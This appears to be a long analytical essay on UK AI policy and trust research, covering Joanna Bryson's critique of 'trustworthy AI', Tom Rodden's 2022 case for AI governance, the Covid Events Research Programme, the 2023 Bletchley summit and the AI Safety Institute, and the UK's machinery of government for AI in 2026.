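In *No One Should Trust AI* (2018), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued that trust is a relationship between peers, and that software is not a peer. Bryson also argued that nobody should need to trust AI, because engineers can build systems that others can check, and the law can hold the people behind them to account. Everyday language supports part of this, since people say they feel betrayed when a friend breaks a promise but only annoyed when an alarm clock fails. Companies that encourage people to feel betrayed by "the AI" may draw attention away from their own decisions.

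The TAS programme can accept most of this argument. "Trustworthy" can mean that a system merits reliance, without implying that it makes promises. In its competition on responsibility, UKRI asked for ways to trace who is responsible for a system's decisions and failures, which is close to what Bryson wants. In the hub-funded paper *User, robot, deployer*, Cameron and Collins (2021) proposed a way of measuring trust that includes the organisation deploying a robot as well as the robot and its user. The public may think similarly. According to the Royal Institution's *What do the UK public really think about science?*, people want to know who controls AI and how it is regulated.

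Knowing who is accountable for a system doesn't establish that the system is reliable. Passengers in a driverless car want to know whom to sue after a crash, but it matters more to them to know beforehand that the brakes work. Bryson's point is strongest as a warning about surveys that ask whether people "trust AI" without specifying the system or the company. Their answers could be about the software, its owner or the regulator, and each would call for a different response.

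### Whether trust research serves adoption

Another worry is that research on trust may do more to promote autonomous systems than to make them safe. If low trust is the problem, a campaign that makes people less worried about a dangerous product would count as a success. The way the programme's backers described their aims gives this worry some basis. McAuley said that technology must engender trust because "only with adoption" can it benefit society, and the business minister, Nadhim Zahawi, spoke of increasing people's confidence. Horizon's account of the hub opens with the damage that public opinion can do to industries such as genetically modified crops and fracking. UKERC's *Fracking may have impacted public trust in new technologies* (2021) similarly suggested that one controversy could harm the reputation of other technologies.

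RAi UK's leadership also took a relaxed view of the largest risks at first. Ramchurn said at the launch that AI "won't threaten humanity", a claim that many AI researchers would dispute. He later served as a senior adviser to the international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, so the consortium did take part in that debate.

The best reply is that four of the six funded nodes studied functionality, resilience, verifiability and security, which are properties of the systems themselves, and only one had trust as its subject. UKRI also required systems to be "demonstrably trustworthy" and subject to meaningful oversight. Adoption is not always at odds with safety, since a driverless car that crashes less often than human drivers prevents injuries only if people ride in it.

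Researchers can separate the two aims by testing a new explanation or label on both a good system and a faulty one. It has helped people judge if they rely more on the good system and less on the faulty one, but if it raises trust in both equally, it has only made them easier to persuade. Researchers also have to be free to publish results that discourage adoption. The legal advice experiments are an encouraging example, because the hub funded them and their main finding was a reason for caution.

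## His case for AI governance and the UK's turn to AI safety in 2023

Rodden's fullest known statement on AI policy is a short 2022 article, *Ensuring AI is embedded in all sectors and regions*. It was based on a talk he gave at the Royal Society that February, at an event the TAS Hub sponsored. His subject was the National AI Strategy, the government's ten-year plan, published in September 2021. He spoke as Chief Scientific Adviser at DCMS, one of the departments behind the plan, so he was unlikely to criticise it in public.

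### What he argued in 2022

Rodden began by arguing for continued investment in AI. The UK had already invested about £2.3 billion, and he wrote that "we must not slow down or take the foot off the accelerator", because competitors would otherwise pull ahead. *Delivering the AI Strategy* (Elliott, 2022), the record of the event, reports that he called for "a doubling down" on that investment in his talk. He also wanted smaller companies in every sector to adopt AI tools, and said that powerful computers and better use of government data were needed. He gave no estimate of what further spending would achieve.

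His second theme was whose views AI would reflect. He did not want "a privileged, white middle-class view", and he thought the pandemic had exposed a lack of fairness across the country. He treated diversity as plainly desirable and did not explain how a more varied workforce would change the systems it built. One plausible example is a developer from Glasgow being the first to notice that a speech recogniser fails on Glaswegian accents, although fixing the fault would still take recordings of people who have them.

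Rodden also wrote that many of AI's problems "have their roots in philosophy and epistemology, not in mathematics". His only example was that "AI" and "intelligence" are not simple concepts. Geraint Rees of University College London, who spoke before him, gave a better example. In medical data, some differences between groups are real features of a disease, which a good system has to keep, while others are prejudices left over from past decisions, and ethical guidelines alone aren't enough to tell them apart.

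If a disease is more common in one group than another, it is mathematically impossible for an imperfect test to give both groups the same rate of false alarms, the same rate of missed cases and equally reliable positive results. Somebody has to make an ethical choice between these kinds of fairness.

Rodden expected technical standards to shape what AI becomes, and he wanted the UK to build its values into them. He also asked how anyone could standardise something so hard to define, but did not answer. One way to avoid this problem is to write standards for particular uses. For example, a rule about the records an employer must keep when software screens job applicants works whether or not anyone calls the software AI.

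His best-supported claim was that the government should bring AI guidelines together, mainly through its Office for AI, because someone building or using an AI system might have to choose between six or seven different ones.

Finally, he suggested that the emerging AI superpowers "may not be nation states", so governments might have to rethink international cooperation. He gave no example in the article, but in the talk he referred to multinational corporations whose reach exceeds that of states. His suggestion has held up well, since within two years the British government was negotiating with AI companies for access to their models.

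### Speed and care

Rodden wanted the UK to move fast and to think carefully. These aims are compatible up to a point, because different people can work on each at the same time. His remark about the accelerator was about research and its commercial use, while most of his calls for care were about definitions, standards and partnerships.

Problems arise when AI is adopted before the standards for it are ready. Suppose a hospital buys a tool for reading scans this year, and the standard for testing such tools is published three years later. By then the hospital will have trained its staff and signed contracts, and the people writing the standard will be under pressure to approve what hospitals already use. Rodden proposed no test for deciding when adoption should wait. The article discusses fairness, trust and good practice, but never mentions safety or risk.

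Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who also spoke at the event, argued that regulation can stimulate innovation, particularly if it earns public trust. This eases some of the tension between the two, because a hospital may buy a product sooner if somebody has checked it. It doesn't help when the checks take a long time and a competitor is ready to sell without them.

### His links to the government's AI papers

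Rodden attended a meeting of the AI Council, a group of outside experts who advised the government, while officials were preparing the 2021 strategy. The minutes list him as an observer on 18 May 2021 (AI Council, 2021). Nick Jennings, who had led ORCHID, was there as a member of the council. An official from the Office for AI described the strategy's emerging themes, and according to the minutes, diversity and public trust ran through the whole plan. Nine months later Rodden placed diversity and trust "at the very heart of the Strategy".

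The minutes record no remark by Rodden. The University of Nottingham credits him with providing the "scientific lead" for a range of digital strategies but doesn't name this one. He was evidently familiar with the strategy before it came out, but what he contributed to it is unknown.

The government's 2022 policy paper on AI regulation proposed a small coordinating layer between existing regulators. Rodden had called for coordination only months earlier, and DCMS was still in charge of digital policy. If the Alan Turing Institute is right that he helped shape the regulatory position on AI, he most likely did so through this proposal. But many others also wanted coordination, and there seems to be no public record of his advice on the paper.

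DSIT then published the white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, on 29 March 2023. In it, ministers asked existing regulators to apply five principles. AI systems should be safe and reliable. Organisations should be open about how they use them and able to explain the results. The systems should treat people fairly, and somebody should oversee them and answer for what they do. People should be able to challenge a harmful decision and obtain a remedy.

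The government planned to regulate uses of AI instead of the technology itself. A chatbot that summarises articles poses little danger, but the same model could injure someone by giving medical advice, so the health regulator would handle that use under its existing powers. A central government team would monitor risks and look for gaps. The government would not create a new AI regulator or, at first, pass a new law, though ministers expected to later require regulators to "have due regard" to the principles.

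Several of Rodden's themes reappear here, including technical standards, British values in international rules and the confusion caused by overlapping requirements. This is weak evidence of his influence, because industry had complained about the same confusion, many respondents to the 2022 paper had asked for stronger central coordination, and Rodden had no formal role at DSIT.

### The Events Research Programme

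The records of the Covid Events Research Programme show much more about how Rodden's post worked. In spring 2021 the law still restricted large gatherings, and ministers exempted selected events so that scientists could study them. According to DCMS's statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), Rodden worked alongside a programme director and the department's head of corporate strategy, and all three reported to a director general responsible for the whole programme.

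He also sat on the ten-member Science Board, which approved the study plans and checked the results, so he helped scrutinise a programme he was helping to run. The UK government's *Information on the Events Research Programme* (2021) calls the board "independently chaired", which is more accurate than DCMS's description of it as independent. Its chair was Theresa Marteau, a behavioural scientist at Cambridge, and it included outside experts in fields such as ventilation and ethics. Rodden also spoke at the Science Media Centre's briefing for journalists on the programme's report.

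The University of Nottingham says the programme had 37 events and more than five million people, but the official DCMS figures are 31 pilots, made up of 120 separate events or performances, with over two million participants. The university may have reached 37 by counting seven Euro 2020 matches separately, which the government's list of 31 pilots groups as one entry. There is no similar explanation for the five million. In *Science in the time of COVID-19* (2022), Marteau, Parker and Edmunds, who all sat on the Science Board, also put attendance at around two million.

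The studies produced mixed evidence. Researchers filmed crowds with more than 750 cameras and measured carbon dioxide, a sign of stale air, in 179 spaces. Infection was harder to measure. In the first phase, only 15% of people returned both of the PCR tests they were asked to take, one around the time of the event and one five days after it.

For the last phase, they used routine national test results. Among people who had tested positive, they compared the infection rate on days 3 to 9 after the event, when an infection caught there would probably show up, with the rate on the days on either side. Each person was compared with themselves, so fixed differences such as age could not distort the result. The infection rate was 1.7 times as high after mainly outdoor, unseated events, mostly music festivals. There was no significant increase after theatre or sporting events.

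Consent, which Rodden had studied for years, caused some of the worst problems. The ethics approval for the last phase required organisers only to inform ticket holders about the research, but two organisers asked for signatures anyway. At one event, fewer than 5% of over 300,000 people signed. Many of the others had probably just ignored the form, but the researchers couldn't treat that as agreement, so they lost the data on everyone who hadn't signed.

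Accounts differ on how much the programme affected policy. Festival Insights' *Government publishes final Events Research Programme reports* (2021) reported that the government called it "instrumental" in the reopening of live events. Marteau and colleagues pointed out that only the first-phase findings were available when England lifted most restrictions on 19 July 2021, and they saw no discernible effect of that evidence on the rules for reopening. Publication had been slow because the first report needed ministers' approval. DCMS did use the findings in its guidance for venues. The members of the Science Board still thought that not running the programme would have been a greater mistake.

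Rodden and his colleagues, then, could get a very large study going within weeks, but ministers decided when to publish and when to reopen.

### The turn to frontier AI in 2023

In 2023 the government shifted its attention towards the most capable general-purpose models, often called frontier AI. DSIT set up the Frontier AI Taskforce under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to build expertise on these models inside government. The AI Council, where Rodden had been an observer, no longer existed by September.

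That month Hogarth explained the urgency to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's inquiry, *Large language models* (2023). He said that the computing power available to a given model had grown by a factor of 100 million in a decade, and that investment in companies trying to build superintelligent AI had gone from $20 million to $20 billion. He expected the growth to continue and thought people were underestimating AI because they don't naturally think in exponentials.

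The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, about a month after Rodden left government. Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative, described its aims a week later in evidence to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). He used "safety" to mean what powerful systems can do and who has access to them, since a terrorist might use one to help make a biological weapon. He also used it to mean whether a system's actions match what its user intends.

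Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI and commissioned a scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Nine leading companies agreed to let a smaller group of governments, which didn't include China, test the next generation of models for the most extreme risks before release. Clifford said the companies' own testing was not enough because they lack governments' secret knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, and because each month of testing keeps a product off the market while rivals catch up.

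The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which would carry out the British tests. No law backed the agreement, so the institute depended on companies' willingness to cooperate. This was a clear early example of Rodden's point about non-state powers.

### Severe risks and everyday use

The new institute and the white paper dealt with different problems. A government tester might spend weeks trying to get an unreleased model to help with a cyberattack, because a single success could matter enormously. A regulator is more likely to check whether a bank's software keeps rejecting applicants from one neighbourhood. Each rejection does less harm, but thousands of people may already be affected. The tester would never see this harm because it depends on the bank's data and how its staff use the software.

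Some academics thought the summit's priorities were wrong. Matthias Holweg, a professor of operations management, called fears of existential risk "misplaced" in comments published by the University of Oxford (2023), and said AI was several stages of development away from being powerful enough to pose such a risk. He was more worried about systems that decide who gets access to finance or education. That concern holds however frontier AI develops, but his argument against worrying about existential risk looks much weaker after three years of rapid progress.

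Clifford rejected the idea that governments had to choose between tackling extreme risks and everyday harms, and told MPs that the summit had treated bias and election interference as safety issues too. But the testing agreement was about extreme risks, and the government built a specialist institute for those while leaving everyday harms mostly to regulators with many other duties.

Rodden's published work deals with the everyday risks of AI. Searches under his name turn up no public statement on catastrophic risk from AI, or on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a post on RAi UK's website by Karanam of University College London, answers "Our survey suggests not", but it isn't evidence of Rodden's own opinion. His silence is also weak evidence of his views, since officials rarely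 publish their private advice and he had left before the summit.

### Criticism of the regulator-led approach

The main complaint about the white paper was that existing regulators don't cover everything. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, argued in 2023 that large parts of the economy had no regulator or only partial oversight. No single body supervises hiring, for example. An applicant rejected by a screening program may have rights under equality and data protection law, but may never learn that software made the decision.

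The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee broadly favoured using existing regulators but wanted the government to check their powers for gaps. It also wanted to know what had happened to the promised legal duty. Its chair, Greg Clark, raised this with the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, in the December session of the committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), asking how a one-clause bill requiring regulators to have regard to the government's own principles could stifle innovation.

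Donelan answered that "rushing to legislate will not help anybody". She said that a law takes about a year to pass and that new models would arrive within six months. She accepted that every country would have to legislate eventually, but thought it would be peculiar to pass a bill on one narrow aspect of AI. Her argument is reasonable against writing detailed rules for frontier models too early, but less convincing against Clark's bill, which would have set no technical requirements and could have stayed in force as the models changed.

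Donelan said the department had not analysed the gaps as formally as the committee wanted, because the answers would keep changing. Her permanent secretary, Sarah Munby, said officials were going through the regulators systematically and that most already had the powers they needed, so the work was largely about guidance. That may have been true, but MPs could not check it without published findings, which the department could have released every year while the review continued.

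The approach continued after the change of government in 2024. In an answer in September 2025, the minister Feryal Clark said that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Lord Holmes was still asking in the Lords for a cross-sector AI bill in June 2026 (Hansard, 2026).

### Policy in late 2026

Andy Burnham's government abolished DSIT in July 2026 and divided its work, as Dods Political Intelligence's *Kanishka Narayan* explains. Research went to an enlarged business department. Digital delivery and online safety went to DCMS, which is again called the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, its name for most of Rodden's time there.

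AI strategy moved to the centre of government. In the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), the government announced an AI Taskforce chaired by Patrick Vallance, who was Government Chief Scientific Adviser for most of the time Rodden advised DCMS. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who attends Cabinet, leads the taskforce in promoting growth and getting public services to use AI. The AI Security Institute, which was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, moved to the same central office.

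This gives AI policy more access to the prime minister, but the lines of authority are complicated. Vallance reports to Burnham, while the taskforce reports to Narayan and the head of the civil service. Dods Political Intelligence also reports the Institute for Government's warning that breaking up DSIT could mean losing focus and expertise. Placing the AI institute next to a body tasked with speeding up adoption could bring safety evidence into decisions earlier, or put pressure on the people producing it. The effect will depend largely on whether the AI institute can publish unwelcome results.

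On 30 November Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

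"Control" could mean several things here. As in the human-agent collectives that Rodden helped describe, people stay in charge only if they can tell when to step in. A person who approves hundreds of an agent's decisions a day without time to read them has formal control but very little real control. The compact would have to address that difference to be of much use. The compact may also delay domestic law, since Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).
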